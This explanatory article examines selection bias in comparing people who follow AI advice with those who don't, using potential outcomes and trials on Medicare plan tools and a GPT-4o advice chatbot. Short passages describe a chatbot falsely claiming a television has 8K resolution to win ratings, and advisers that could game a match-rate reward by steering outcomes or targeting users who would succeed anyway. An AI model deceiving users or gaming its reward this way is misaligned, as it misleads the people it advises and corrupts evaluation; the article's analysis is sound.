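# Selection bias when comparing people who follow AI advice with people who ignore it

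## The comparison and what it is meant to show

An AI adviser is a system that recommends actions, forecasts outcomes, or does both. Researchers have built advisers for intensive-care doctors and pension savers, and companies sell them to employers as coaches for staff. A common way to judge an adviser is to compare people who acted in line with its advice with people who did not. The first group often fares better. The advice may cause some of that gap, but some of it may be selection bias, the part that would exist even if nobody had acted on the advice, because the two groups differed to begin with. Statisticians met the same problem long before AI, in studies of drugs, schooling and job training, and many of their methods for dealing with it rely on random assignment.

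A typical case comes from intensive care. In *Enhancing predictive modeling for respiratory support with LLM-driven guideline adherence*, Lu, Miller and colleagues (2025) reviewed 1,261 stays at a San Diego hospital system between 2016 and 2023. The patients were at high risk of respiratory failure, and doctors had given them either high-flow oxygen through the nose or noninvasive ventilation, which usually means pressurised air through a mask, to try to avoid a breathing tube and a mechanical ventilator. A statistical model predicted how each patient would do on either treatment, and a large language model then checked the result against clinical guidelines and issued a recommendation. The AI system recommended high-flow oxygen for 205 patients. Of the 188 who had received it, 46 (24.5%) ended up on a ventilator, compared with 9 of the 17 (52.9%) who had received the mask instead. The main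 figure in the abstract, a 97% relative increase in risk, depends on those 17 patients. Where the system recommended the mask, patients who had received it also ended up on a ventilator less often than those who had not, but the gap was much narrower (21.2% against 28.7%).

Companies make similar claims. Valence, which sells an AI coach, reports in *Does AI coaching move performance?* (2026) that among 11,000 employees of a technology company, "power users" of the coach had 31% higher odds of moving up a performance band. But Valence measured how intensely people used the coach, not whether they followed its suggestions.

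Suppose a careers service's adviser tells every user that they will find work within six months if they take a certain course. Of the 1,000 users who take the course, 800 find work, compared with 500 of the 1,000 who decline. The service announces that users who followed the advice did better, and that the adviser's forecasts came true more often for them.

### What the announcement seems to establish

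Most readers would take the announcement as support for three claims, each of which needs its own evidence: that the advice helps people, that the adviser can predict what will happen to them, and that the adviser influences what happens to them.

The match rate is the share of cases in which the outcome equals the forecast the adviser recorded beforehand. The forecast has to be recorded beforehand because anyone can make one fit once the outcome is known. Among the course-takers, the match rate is 80%. Foresight is how accurate the forecast would have been if the user had never seen it. Influence is any change in the outcome that comes from showing the user the advice. A high match rate can come from either, since the adviser may have picked out people who were going to find work anyway or helped people find work who otherwise would not have.

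Whether advice helps is a separate question from whether its forecast is accurate. Suppose an adviser tells a user that she will not get into nursing school, so she never applies. The forecast matches the outcome, but the adviser has harmed her. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) examines medical cases in which a model's predictions stay accurate while decisions based on them harm patients. A self-defeating forecast, by contrast, can help people even though it turns out wrong. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of a forecast of rising Covid-19 cases that leads policymakers to impose social distancing, after which cases do not rise.

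An outcome-steering adviser is one whose advice moves users towards the outcomes the adviser forecast or is rewarded for. The definition concerns the advice's effects, so the adviser need not intend them. Steering can be benign, as when a doctor reminds a patient to finish the antibiotics and so steers the patient towards the recovery the doctor predicted. It becomes a problem when the rewarded outcome is not the one the user would want. This is an old concern with human experts. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) deals with experts who have a stake in a decision and would like to shade their forecasts to get the decision they prefer, and it proposes scoring rules that still give them an incentive to forecast honestly.

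### Acting in line with advice and acting because of it

A follower is a user who saw the advice and acted in line with it, whether or not the advice was the reason. For example, a user who had signed up for a course the week before the AI recommended it counts as a follower.

The doctors in San Diego do not meet even that definition, because Lu and colleagues computed the recommendations afterwards from old records and no doctor ever saw one. The advice could not have influenced anyone, yet a gap of 28 percentage points still appeared. High-flow oxygen may have been the better treatment for those patients, or the 17 who got the mask may have been sicker in ways the records do not capture. The researchers acknowledge that confounding by indication, meaning that doctors choose a treatment because of the patient's condition, may explain part of the result.

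Descriptions of such studies easily shift from saying that clinicians' decisions matched a model's recommendations to saying that clinicians followed them. Lu and colleagues made this shift in the preprint of their article, *Enhancing Predictive Modeling for Respiratory Support with LLM-Driven Guideline Adherence*. They wrote of the benefit or risk "associated with following model-predicted guidance", although nobody had been given any guidance to follow. A similar shift occurred in descriptions of the AI Clinician, an earlier system that learned from past records how to dose fluids and blood-pressure drugs for sepsis. The original article, *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), reports that mortality was lowest where clinicians' actual doses "matched the AI policy". Imperial College London's press release, *AI doctor could boost chance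 of survival for sepsis patients*, also refers to matching. A later review, *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applied at the Point of Care*, instead reports that mortality was lower when prescribers "followed" the suggestions.

According to IEEE Spectrum's *“AI Clinician” Makes Treatment Plans for Patients With Sepsis*, the system's developers planned a first hospital test that would hide its recommendations from doctors and check whether patients fared better when their doctors independently chose the same treatment. The recommendations couldn't influence the doctors in this design, but the doctors would still choose the treatment, so the test would share the main weakness of the San Diego figures.

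Even when people do see the advice, much of their agreement with it may predate it. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), an experiment on pension portfolios with 400 participants, the distance between a person's final choice and the AI's recommendation depended mostly on the distance before they saw the advice. Each extra unit of initial distance was associated with an extra 0.925 of a unit of final distance.

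*Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes two ways to measure reliance on advice rather than mere agreement with it. When researchers have recorded each person's decision before the advice appears, they can look only at cases where that decision differed from the AI's and count how often the person switches, although people who decide twice sometimes change their minds unprompted. Without an earlier decision, researchers can compare the advised group with a control group that got no advice. If 40% of the control group disagree with the AI about a case and only 30% of the advised group do, the advice has removed 10 of a possible 40 points of disagreement, an acceptance rate of 25%. The careers service has neither kind of data, so it knows who took the course but not who would have taken it without the advice.

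### One person and two possible actions

Amira, a user of the service, can take the course or skip it. Her outcome is Y(1) if she takes it and Y(0) if she skips it, where 1 means she finds work within six months and 0 means she does not. These two values are called her potential outcomes, and the effect of the course on her is Y(1) − Y(0). Jerzy Neyman introduced potential outcomes in 1923 for randomised experiments, and Donald Rubin later extended them to studies without randomisation.

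Suppose Amira takes the course and finds work. Then Y(1) = 1, and the service counts her as a follower with a good outcome and a matching forecast. Y(0) can never be known. If Y(0) = 0, the course got her the job, and if Y(0) = 1, she would have found work without it, but her record is the same in both cases.

Nobody can observe the effect for one person, but an experimenter can estimate an average over many. Toss a coin for each of 2,000 users, send the heads on the course, keep the tails off it, and suppose for now that everyone complies. The coin has no connection with anyone's ambition, savings or qualifications. Apart from chance, then, the heads and the tails have the same average Y(1) and the same average Y(0), and chance differences shrink as the groups grow. The heads reveal the average of Y(1), the tails reveal the average of Y(0), and subtraction gives the average effect:

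E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = E[Y | heads] − E[Y | tails]

The careers service's 30-point gap compares Y(1) among people who chose the course with Y(0) among people who declined it. Because the service didn't assign people to the course at random, the gap combines the effect of the course with any differences that already existed between the two groups.

Potential outcomes can also define foresight and influence precisely, but with a different pair of outcomes. One is what happens if the user sees the forecast, and the other is what happens if the adviser records it and the user never sees it. For the plain forecast "this user will find work within six months", there are four possible combinations of these outcomes.

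| Outcome if the user never sees the forecast | Outcome if the user sees it | Result when shown | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds work | Finds work | Match | Foresight, no influence |
| No work | Finds work | Match | Influence towards the forecast |
| Finds work | No work | Miss | Influence spoiled a forecast that would have been right |
| No work | No work | Miss | Neither foresight nor influence |

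The match rate combines the top two rows. Separating them requires outcomes from users who never saw their forecast, which is why researchers run experiments that withhold advice at random.

### Forecasts that only followers can test

The careers service, however, made a conditional forecast rather than a plain one. "Take this course and you will find work" predicts Y(1) but not Y(0). Amira took the course, so her outcome tests the forecast. If another user skips the course, his outcome does not make the forecast right or wrong, whether or not he finds work, because he never met its condition. "Accuracy among non-followers" therefore has no direct meaning for a forecast like this.

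The service compares its 80% with a figure of 50%, which is only the share of non-takers who found work without the course. Every user got the same forecast of success, so the forecast came true whenever the user found work, and only then. The service's claim about its forecasts therefore repeats its claim about outcomes and adds no evidence for it.

An adviser could instead forecast the outcome of both choices, such as an 80% chance of work with the course and 50% without. The model in San Diego did this for its two treatments. Each person then tests only one of the forecasts, and the people who test a given forecast are not a random sample. In *Prediction under interventions*, Keogh and van Geloven (2023) point out that medical predictions of this type can't be checked against the outcomes of patients who had some other treatment, and that scoring them only on patients who did have the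 treatment is prone to selection bias. In the course example, the 80% forecast might be right for the people who took the course but far too high for those who declined it, had they taken it. Keogh and van Geloven also cite a review in which none of the 13 studies of such predictions had assessed how well they performed.

A conditional forecast such as "many cases without distancing, few with it" can be right whatever the government decides, whereas a flat forecast of many cases would prompt the distancing that makes it wrong. Boeken and colleagues show that conditional forecasting works when the forecast affects the outcome only through the action and nothing else influences both the action and the outcome. They call a conditional forecast observationally correct if it is right for the actions that people may take once the forecast is out, and counterfactually correct if it is right for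 the actions that nobody then takes. The forecast itself affects which actions nobody takes. If an adviser warns everyone that they will stay unemployed without the course, and everyone then takes it, no outcome can contradict the warning.

The standard way to reward forecasters for accuracy is a proper scoring rule, which gives an honest forecast the best expected score. One example is the Brier score, which penalises the squared gap between the stated probability and the result. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) explains that the usual reasoning behind these rules fails when the user always follows the advice and only the chosen action's outcome is observed, because the advice then determines which forecasts can be tested. One known fix is to choose the action partly at random, so that every action has some chance of being taken whatever the adviser recommends.

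### Why training on later outcomes raises the question

Developers commonly tune language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argued in *RLHS* that ratings given straight after a conversation reward a model for raising users' expectations, even unjustified ones. In their shopping example, a chatbot falsely assures a customer that a television has 8K resolution, and the customer is pleased until the television arrives. Their remedy, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, delays the rating until a model has simulated what the user would decide and how that decision would turn out. The evaluator, which during training is another language model, then rates the advice in light of that outcome. The chatbot's claim doesn't change the simulated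 television's resolution, so the incentive to exaggerate goes away.

The researchers tried the method on shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice about online courses. They then ran the shopping task with 200 people, randomly assigned to a chatbot trained on either immediate or hindsight ratings. People's immediate ratings of the two chatbots were almost equal, at 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. The regret rate, based on whether buyers kept or returned the item once they knew what they had bought, was 64% with the immediate-rating chatbot and 23% with the hindsight one. Average utility, on a scale where an unsuitable purchase scores −1 and no purchase scores 0, was −0.16 with the immediate-rating chatbot and 0.43 with the hindsight one.

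Liang and colleagues aimed to reduce misleading advice, and they neither tested for steering nor showed any. But a reward that depends on what happens after the user acts can rise because the advice is more informative, or because it moves users towards outcomes that score well. Developers already train forecasting models on real outcomes. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) rewarded a language model with proper scoring rules once real events resolved, and improved its Brier score by 27%. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) trained another on more than 2,100 questions from the prediction market Polymarket that had already resolved, so the model's forecasts could not change the answers. An adviser that talks to the people whose outcomes it forecasts can change those outcomes. If its reward rises with its match rate, training could favour influencing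 outcomes as readily as predicting them, and its followers would show a high match rate in either case.

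## How followers and non-followers differ before any advice is given

The careers service can use simple algebra to split its 30-point gap exactly into the effect of the course and the differences that already existed, but not to work out how large each part is.

### Splitting the gap in two

Write F = 1 for followers and F = 0 for non-followers. The raw gap compares Y(1) among followers with Y(0) among non-followers:

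E[Y(1) | F = 1] − E[Y(0) | F = 0]

Now subtract and add back E[Y(0) | F = 1], the average outcome that followers would have had without the action. The total stays the same, and the terms regroup as follows:

raw gap = (E[Y(1) | F = 1] − E[Y(0) | F = 1]) + (E[Y(0) | F = 1] − E[Y(0) | F = 0])

The first bracket is the average effect of the action on followers. The second is selection bias, the difference in average outcomes between followers and non-followers if neither group had acted.

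Peng Ding's textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) derives the same identity and calls the raw gap the "prima facie" (first-impression) effect. If a coin toss decides who acts, the second bracket is zero, apart from chance. Ding stresses that this is a stronger guarantee than making the groups alike in age, education and whatever else the researchers measured.

The identity holds regardless of why people follow advice. From its records, the service can calculate followers' average outcome with the action and non-followers' average outcome without it. It cannot calculate the third average in the identity, which is followers' average outcome without the action.

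### The training course with both outcomes known

Suppose we knew both potential outcomes for every user of a careers service like Amira's. The users fall into three types, according to whether they would take the course with and without the adviser's recommendation.

| Type of user | Share of all users | Find work without the course | Find work with the course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-takers, who enrol with or without the advice | 20% | 70% | 80% |
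| Compliers, who enrol only if advised to | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| Never-takers, who do not enrol either way | 40% | 30% | 35% |

The adviser recommends the course to everyone. Out of every 100 users, 60 enrol, and 40 of those 60 (66.7%) find work: 16 always-takers and 24 compliers. Of the 40 never-takers, 12 (30%) find work. The raw gap in job rates is 36.7 percentage points.

Without the course, 14 of the always-takers and 20 of the compliers would have found work, or 34 of the 60 followers (56.7%). The course therefore raised followers' job rate by 10 points. The other 26.7 points of the gap between followers and non-followers, almost three-quarters of it, are selection bias.

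The service's records contain only the 66.7% and the 30%. Those figures would be the same if the course did nothing and 66.7% of followers would have found work anyway. They would also be the same if 80% of followers would have found work without the course, in which case the course lowered their employment rate by 13.3 points and a selection bias of 50 points hid the harm. The share of followers who would have found work without the course could in principle be anywhere from 0% to 100%, so the records alone are consistent with an effect on followers anywhere between +66.7 and −33.3 points. More records of the same kind would not narrow that range.

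The 10 points are also the effect of the course rather than the advice. The advice raised the job rate by an average of only 6.7 points across all followers, because a third of them are always-takers, who would have enrolled without any recommendation.

### Where the differences come from

Motivation and skill are the most familiar sources of selection. Someone who signs up for a course probably also sends off more applications and prepares for interviews. These habits raise Y(0), so they push selection bias upwards and make the advice look better than it is. In the example, always-takers have a 70% chance of finding work without the course, and never-takers have a 30% chance.

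Circumstances that make advice easier to follow often also make a good outcome more likely. A user with savings, childcare and a short bus ride into town will find it easier both to attend a course and to take a job. But need can have the opposite effect. People who have been out of work for two years may try anything the adviser suggests, while people with better prospects don't bother. Followers then start out worse off, and the raw gap in outcomes understates how much the action helped them.

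Advice may also match what people already meant to do. This was common in the pension experiment, *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, where people's starting points mostly determined how close they ended up to the AI's recommendation. The direction of the resulting bias depends on how good the existing plans were. If competent investors tend to reach the AI's answer on their own, followers will include more of them and will do well whether or not the AI helps. If the AI repeats a popular mistake, many of its followers will be people who were about to make that mistake anyway.

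Some users ignore advice because they know something that the adviser does not. Suppose most never-takers in the course example decline because an employer has already promised them a job, which raises the share of never-takers who find work without the course from 30% to 75%. Nothing changes for the followers, and the course still adds 10 points to their job rate. But the raw gap is now −8.3 points, the sum of an effect of +10 and a selection bias of −18.3. A service that judged the course by this gap would cancel it even though it helps the people who take it.

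There is some evidence that better-informed people follow advice less, though it concerns advice from doctors rather than AI. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) reports a healthcare experiment in which physicians rated patients' adherence to their recommendations 5.7 percentage points lower when patients had been exposed to AI advice. The survey included only 171 physicians. The paper also cites earlier work by Finkelstein and colleagues (2022) that found lower adherence among patients with access to medical expertise. Lower adherence doesn't show that the patients were right to depart from the advice.

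People often wrongly think they know better than the AI. In the pension experiment, 27% of participants believed that their own first portfolio beat the AI's on both return and risk, and only 3% were right. Those who were wrong moved about 14% of the way from their first portfolio to the AI's, compared with 26% for everyone else. The researchers asked about these beliefs after the final choice, so some participants may have convinced themselves that a portfolio was good because they had already decided to keep it. Still, people can ignore advice because they have inside knowledge or because they are overconfident, and these reasons bias the comparison with followers in opposite directions.

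Finally, the adviser can create selection through its choice of whom to advise. Suppose it learns to recognise always-takers and recommends the course only to them. All of them follow, and 80% find work. The remaining users, who now include the compliers, do not enrol, and 40% of them find work. The gap between followers and everyone else rises to 40 points, of which 10 are the effect of the course and 30 are selection. But the advice now has no effect, because everyone who receives it would have enrolled anyway. The adviser's forecast that course-takers will find work also comes true for 80% of followers instead of 66.7%. An adviser rewarded for its match rate among followers would therefore do better by targeting always-takers than by advising the people it could help.

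A product can attract a particular kind of user without deliberately targeting them. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* describes an experiment by Chapkovski and colleagues (2024) on trading apps that reward users with confetti and achievement badges. Participants traded more on platforms with these features, but 70% of the difference came from selection. This selection was linked to less financially literate participants, who tend to trade more with or without these features.

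Several of these sources of bias are usually present at once, and their effects may partly cancel out. A selection bias near zero can therefore mean that the two groups were similar, or that the followers were more motivated but the non-followers were better informed.

### Selection on levels and selection on gains

Selection bias as defined so far, which economists call selection on levels, concerns how people would fare without the action. There is also selection on gains (some economists say "on slopes") if people who take the action would gain more or less from it than people who don't. *Nonparametric Causal Decomposition of Group Disparities* (2023) gives the standard measure, which is the average effect on people who took the action minus the average effect on everyone.

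In the course example, the course adds 10 points for the 60% of users who follow the advice and would add 5 points for the 40% who don't. The average effect over all users is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8 points, so selection on gains is 10 − 8 = 2 points. The raw gap then has three parts:

raw gap = average effect on everyone + selection on gains + selection on levels

36.7 = 8 + 2 + 26.7

Whether those 2 points count as an error depends on the question. If the service wants to know how much the course helped the people who took it, the answer is 10 points, and selection on gains is not a problem. If a government is considering making the course compulsory, it would be adding the never-takers, who would gain only 5 points each, so even a perfect estimate of the effect on followers would be twice the effect on the people added.

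Selection on gains is positive when people have a fair idea of what suits them and act on it. It is negative when the people with the most to gain don't realise it or find the adviser hard to use. Selection on gains and selection on baseline outcomes can easily have opposite signs. This is more likely with an outcome such as finding work, because a user who already has a 95% chance of a job can gain at most 5 percentage points from any course.

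### A trial that estimated both kinds

Evaluators in practice never see both potential outcomes for the same person, but a randomised trial can sometimes provide enough information to separate the effect of advice from differences that already existed between followers and non-followers. *How do Humans Interact with Algorithms?* (Bundorf, Polyakova and Tai-Seale, 2019) separates the two for an online adviser that helped older Americans choose prescription drug insurance. Under Medicare Part D, the public programme that subsidises this insurance, people choose from roughly 25 private plans and may change plan once a year. Fewer than one in ten do, although many could save money by switching.

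In 2016 the researchers wrote to 29,451 patients of a large medical group in California, offering a $50 gift certificate for taking part. Only 1,185 people (4%) enrolled, and the researchers randomly assigned them to three groups. The first group (410 people) could use a tool that imported their prescriptions from their medical records and estimated what each plan would cost them. It also gave each plan an expert score, based on that cost and an official quality rating, and marked the top three as recommended. The second group (391 people) got the same tool without the visible scores and recommendations. The control group (384 people) saw only a reminder of the enrolment deadline and links to public sources of help. Everyone got the same emails, so nobody learned which group they were in until they logged in to the study website.

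In a final survey, 928 people reported which plan they now had. In the control group, 28% had switched, nearly three times the national rate, probably because the trial attracted people who were already inclined to shop around. Assignment to the expert tool raised switching by 8 percentage points. Only 81% of the people assigned to the tool used it, so the researchers applied instrumental variables to estimate the effect of use, which was 10 points. In many trials this method gives the effect only for compliers, the people who use the tool if assigned to it and not otherwise. The control group in this trial had no access to the tool, so everyone who used it was a complier and the estimate applies to all of them.

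The researchers then made the comparison that a company with no control over access would make, between people who used the expert tool and people who used neither version. Users were 17 points more likely to have switched. By the identity, 10 of those points are the effect of the tool and 7 are selection. In the first version of the paper, Bundorf and colleagues wrote that many of those who used the tool had been planning to switch anyway. The June 2020 revision gives the same split for other outcomes, including these:

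| Outcome | Gap between users and non-users | Effect of using the expert tool | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched plan | +17 points | +10 points | +7 points |
| Chose one of the three top-scoring plans | +11 points | +7 points | +4 points |
| Change in expected cost | −$158 | −$116 | −$42 |
| Spent over an hour choosing | +10 points | +10 points | 0 |
| Very satisfied with the process | +7 points | +10 points | −3 points |

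The direction of selection bias depends on the outcome. Users would have saved more money than non-users even without help, so the raw gap overstates the tool's effect on savings. But users also seem to have been slightly harder to satisfy, so the raw gap in satisfaction understates the tool's benefit. These estimates of how much of each gap is due to selection are rough. The 10-point effect on switching has a standard error of 5 points, and a 3-point difference in satisfaction could easily be chance. Switching plans is also not always an improvement, particularly since the advice changed how much people valued different plan features.

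### Why the two estimates of selection differ

The control group shows selection more directly. Its members decided whether to log in before they knew that they would not get the tool. Those who logged in were 21 percentage points more likely to switch plans than those who did not, and their expected costs fell by $169 more. The tool cannot explain either difference, because nobody in the group saw it.

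Bundorf and colleagues treat the 7 points as a lower bound on selection and the 21 points as an upper bound because the control group's page included a reminder. If the reminder prompted some people to switch, it accounts for part of the 21-point difference, and selection must be smaller than 21 points. They also argue that the reminder would have raised switching in the control group, the benchmark for the tool, so the first method could understate both the tool's effect and the selection. They think the true figure is close to 21 points because earlier research had found that generic reminders do little.

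But the two estimates also compare different people, which may explain most of the difference between them. The 17-point gap is between users of the expert tool and the 431 people in the survey who used neither version of the tool. Of these, 313 were in the control group, and 271 of the 313 had logged in to the website and would presumably have used the tool if allowed. Only 160 of the 431, or 37%, had chosen not to log in. If willing users are 21 points more likely to switch than unwilling ones, and only 37% of the comparison group is unwilling, the selection bias should be about 0.37 × 21, or 8 points. This is very close to the 7 points the researchers found, and the calculation doesn't assume any reminder effect.

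When a company evaluates its adviser by comparing people who accepted it with people who declined the same offer, the comparison includes the kind of selection reflected in the 21-point estimate. For plan switching, that selection would be about twice as large as the tool's effect. The 21-point estimate is uncertain, however, because only 42 of the control members who answered the survey had not logged in.

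### The people who stayed away

To study selection on gains, the researchers had to estimate how much the tool would have helped the 28,266 people who never joined the trial. They used a generalised random forest, a machine-learning method that repeatedly splits the participants by characteristics such as age, sex, income and number of prescriptions to find groups in which the tool had larger or smaller effects. They then applied the resulting pattern to everyone they had invited, whose medical records contained the same ten characteristics.

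Offering the expert tool was predicted to increase switching by an average of 9 points among people who joined and about 3 points more among people who did not. The share who signed up fell steadily as the predicted effect rose. Predicted effects were larger for older people and for women, but people with small and large predicted effects differed most in their familiarity with technology. In the previous three years, 99% of the fifth of invited patients with the smallest predicted effects had used their online medical record, compared with 40% of the fifth with the largest.

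Selection on levels was therefore positive in this trial, so the raw gap between users and non-users is larger than the tool's effect on its users. Selection on gains was apparently negative, which means the tool would probably have helped non-users more than it helped users. *How Do Consumers Interact with Digital Expert Advice?* (2024), the published version of the paper, also reports both patterns in its abstract.

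The finding about gains is much less secure than the finding about levels. The researchers could not statistically rule out that the tool had the same effect on everyone. Their predictions also extend far beyond the people they observed. About 96% of participants had used their online records, so the estimates for people who had not are based on around 50 participants spread over three groups. Among everyone invited, almost a third had not used their records. The method also assumes that people who joined and people who didn't would respond to the tool in the same way if they matched on the ten characteristics, even though one group had answered the letter and the other had ignored it.

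A separate calculation in the working paper gives a milder result. The researchers estimated how much each invited person could save by moving to the top-scoring plan. About 4% of those invited took part, whether their possible saving was large or small.

Bundorf and colleagues suggest two reasons why the people who would respond most to the tool might stay away. Those who rarely use a computer may have sensibly judged that an online tool was not worth the trouble. Or they may have underestimated the benefit, for instance by not realizing that another plan would cover their drugs more generously. The trial does not show which reason mattered more. In either case, simply offering the tool to everybody, as Medicare does with its own plan finder, would mostly reach people who were going to shop around anyway.

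## An AI advice trial in which followers of hobby tips improved too

Bundorf and colleagues could measure selection because they kept their tool from the control group. In a chatbot trial, researchers can decide who has which conversation, but not who acts on the advice over the following weeks. They can still learn about selection by giving one group advice that should not produce the benefit being studied. If the people who follow that advice do better anyway, something other than the advice is probably responsible. A large British trial included such a group, and the people in it who followed the advice did better.

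### How the trial worked

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 2,302 adults broadly representative of the UK population. Most of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. Participants first answered questionnaires about their health, mood and well-being. They also chose one area (health, careers or relationships) and answered questions about their own problems in it.

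The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one of nine versions of a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model then in wide use. In eight versions, the chatbot discussed a problem from the area the participant had chosen. These versions covered every combination of three settings: whether the chatbot's instructions stressed safety, whether they called for specific steps instead of general advice, and whether they included the participant's personal details and questionnaire answers. In the ninth version, the control, the chatbot discussed a hobby or interest. It had no instructions to give advice on hobbies, but it still gave about 0.4 pieces of advice per exchange.

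Participants repeated the questionnaires right after the chat and again two to three weeks later, when they also reported whether they had followed the advice. About 95% completed the follow-up, with no sign that dropout differed between versions. Among those who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6% said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of those who had discussed a hobby. The researchers assigned the conversations at random, so apart from chance, the type of conversation caused this 16-point difference. Part of the reason may be that the hobby chatbot offered less advice to follow.

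### The follower gaps and the randomised difference

The researchers measured well-being by combining 90 questionnaire items on topics such as depression, anxiety, physical symptoms, social life and feelings about work. They used factor analysis, which estimates a single underlying quantity from how people's answers vary together. They then subtracted each person's score before the chat from their later scores. One unit on such a scale is usually close to one standard deviation of the starting scores. If so, a gain of 0.11 would move a person from the 50th percentile of the population to about the 54th.

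The table gives differences in how much well-being changed, with 95% intervals in brackets. Followers are the people who later said they had followed the advice.

| Comparison | Right after the chat | Two to three weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Followers minus non-followers, personal advice | 0.05 (0.01 to 0.09) | 0.11 (0.06 to 0.15) |
| Followers minus non-followers, hobby advice | 0.13 (0.03 to 0.24) | 0.17 (0.06 to 0.28) |
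| Personal-advice group minus hobby group | −0.09 (−0.15 to −0.03) | −0.02 (−0.07 to 0.04) |

People who discussed a personal problem felt worse right after the chat than people who discussed a hobby, and by the follow-up there was no clear difference between the groups. The bottom row therefore doesn't support crediting the advice. A company with only the personal-advice figures could still announce that people who follow its chatbot's advice about their problems feel better weeks later.

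The researchers' statistical model estimates separate averages for followers and non-followers, and they appear to have weighted the two equally when comparing the groups. A purely randomised comparison would weight them by their actual numbers. That weighting changes the follow-up difference from −0.02 to about −0.01, which does not affect the conclusion.

Giving the chatbot personal details made a small difference. The share of people who reported following its advice was 77.7% with these details and 73.6% without them, and well-being at follow-up was 0.05 higher with them (0.01 to 0.08). People in the personalised conversations still ended up no better off than the hobby group. The averages also did not seem to mask harm to a minority, since roughly 6–8% of participants in every version of the conversation got noticeably worse on short screening tests for depression and anxiety.

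Every group in the trial had a conversation, so the trial cannot show whether either kind of chat was better than none. It also did not randomise whether people followed the advice. The randomised result is the effect of being given one conversation instead of the other, averaged over people who followed the advice and people who didn't. Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice* nevertheless described the impact of following the advice as "negligible".

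The follower gaps are also relative, so they would be the same if followers' well-being had stayed level while everyone else's fell. Luettgau and colleagues write that well-being improved among people who followed advice, but also that by the follow-up it had returned to roughly its starting level whether or not people had followed the advice.

### Why compare with hobby advice

Epidemiologists call this kind of comparison a negative control. According to *Negative controls and how to use them*, a good one has no causal link to the outcome of interest but is affected by the same hidden differences between people (unmeasured confounding). For example, *Persistence with Statins and Onset of Rheumatoid Arthritis* describes a study of people prescribed statins, which lower cholesterol. Those who kept taking the pills had 10–15% fewer accidents, such as falls, burns and car crashes, than those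 who did not. Statins should not prevent car crashes, so the likely explanation is that careful people are better at both taking pills and avoiding accidents. A gap between people who take their pills and people who don't can appear even when the pills are placebos, as it did among heart patients in the Coronary Drug Project.

The same reasoning applies to the chatbot trial, where each follower gap again splits into an effect and selection bias:

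0.11 = effect of following personal advice + selection bias in the personal-advice group

0.17 = effect of following hobby advice + selection bias in the hobby group

If hobby tips do nothing for well-being, the whole 0.17 gap in that group is selection bias. If selection bias is equally large in the personal-advice group, it more than accounts for that group's 0.11 gap, so the gap cannot be credited to the personal advice. *Are there non-linear relationships between alcohol consumption and long-term health?*, a review of observational studies, gives the general rule that an association supports a causal claim if it is larger than the one in the negative control, and otherwise suggests a shared bias.

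The personal advice may still have had an effect. Only about 250 people were in the hobby group, compared with 2,046 in the personal-advice group, so the hobby gap is imprecise. A rough calculation from the two published intervals puts the personal-advice gap minus the hobby gap between −0.18 and +0.06. Even if selection bias was the same in both groups, following personal advice could have helped people by up to 0.06 more than following hobby advice did.

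Hobby advice is also an imperfect negative control. Someone who takes up running or joins a choir because a chatbot suggested it may well feel better as a result. If so, some of the 0.17 is a real effect, and the comparison can only test whether personal advice helped its followers more than hobby advice did. Selection bias may also differ between the two kinds of advice, because trying a new recipe probably takes less resolve than confronting a manager. *Negative controls*, another methods paper, points out that measurement error can also produce a gap in a negative control, so the gap need not come from hidden differences between people.

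### What else could produce both gaps

Participants completed the first follow-up questionnaire immediately after the chat, before they had any real chance to act on the advice. Those who would later report following it had already gained more than the others, by 0.05 in the personal-advice group and 0.13 in the hobby group. Acting on the advice cannot explain these early gaps. The early gap was about half the size of the later one in the personal-advice group and about three-quarters the size in the hobby group.

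Over the next two to three weeks, the gaps for personal and hobby advice grew by similar amounts, 0.06 and 0.04. If the early advantage lasted, acting on the advice could have added at most this growth, unless some other difference between the groups was narrowing the gaps. If the early advantage was a passing good mood, acting on the advice could account for more of the later gap.

Luettgau and colleagues suggest that some people arrived more motivated to change their lives, which made them more likely both to follow advice and to improve. Subtracting each person's starting score removes stable differences in happiness, but not differences in who was about to get happier. This explanation fits the gaps in both groups, and could also fit the early gaps if motivated people found the conversation more encouraging. People who said right after the chat that they intended to follow the advice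 were more likely to report doing so, but their intention could reflect the quality of the advice as much as their motivation, so the trial leaves this explanation open.

Perhaps doing something new lifts people's spirits whatever the suggestion is. That would explain why the gaps grew in both groups, but not why they were there at the start. The randomised comparison is too imprecise to test this explanation. Personal conversations led about 16 more people in every 100 to report following advice. If following advice raised each of those people's well-being by 0.17, the group's average would rise by only about 0.03, which is within the published interval of −0.07 to 0.04. Discussing a personal problem can also affect well-being directly, so even a precise difference between the groups would not isolate the effect of following advice.

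**Some participants may have wanted to please the researchers.** Participants often guess what a study is meant to find and answer accordingly, a problem psychologists call demand characteristics. *User Perceptions of an LLM-Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal of Stress* (2026) lists it as a limitation of its own before-and-after measurements of a chatbot exercise. In the British trial, such participants could have said they felt better after the chat, then said weeks later that they had followed the advice and still felt better. About a quarter of the personal-advice group said they had not followed the advice, so not everyone can have answered this way, but a minority would be enough to create a gap of 0.11.

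Participants' ratings of the advice do not help separate these explanations. At follow-up, the researchers asked, "Did the advice you followed make you feel better?" On a five-point scale, followers' answers were 1.00 point higher than non-followers' for personal advice and 0.98 points higher for hobby advice. A real benefit, a generally positive outlook or a wish to please would each produce this pattern. The question was also worded for people who had followed advice, so it is hard to know what non-followers meant by their answers.

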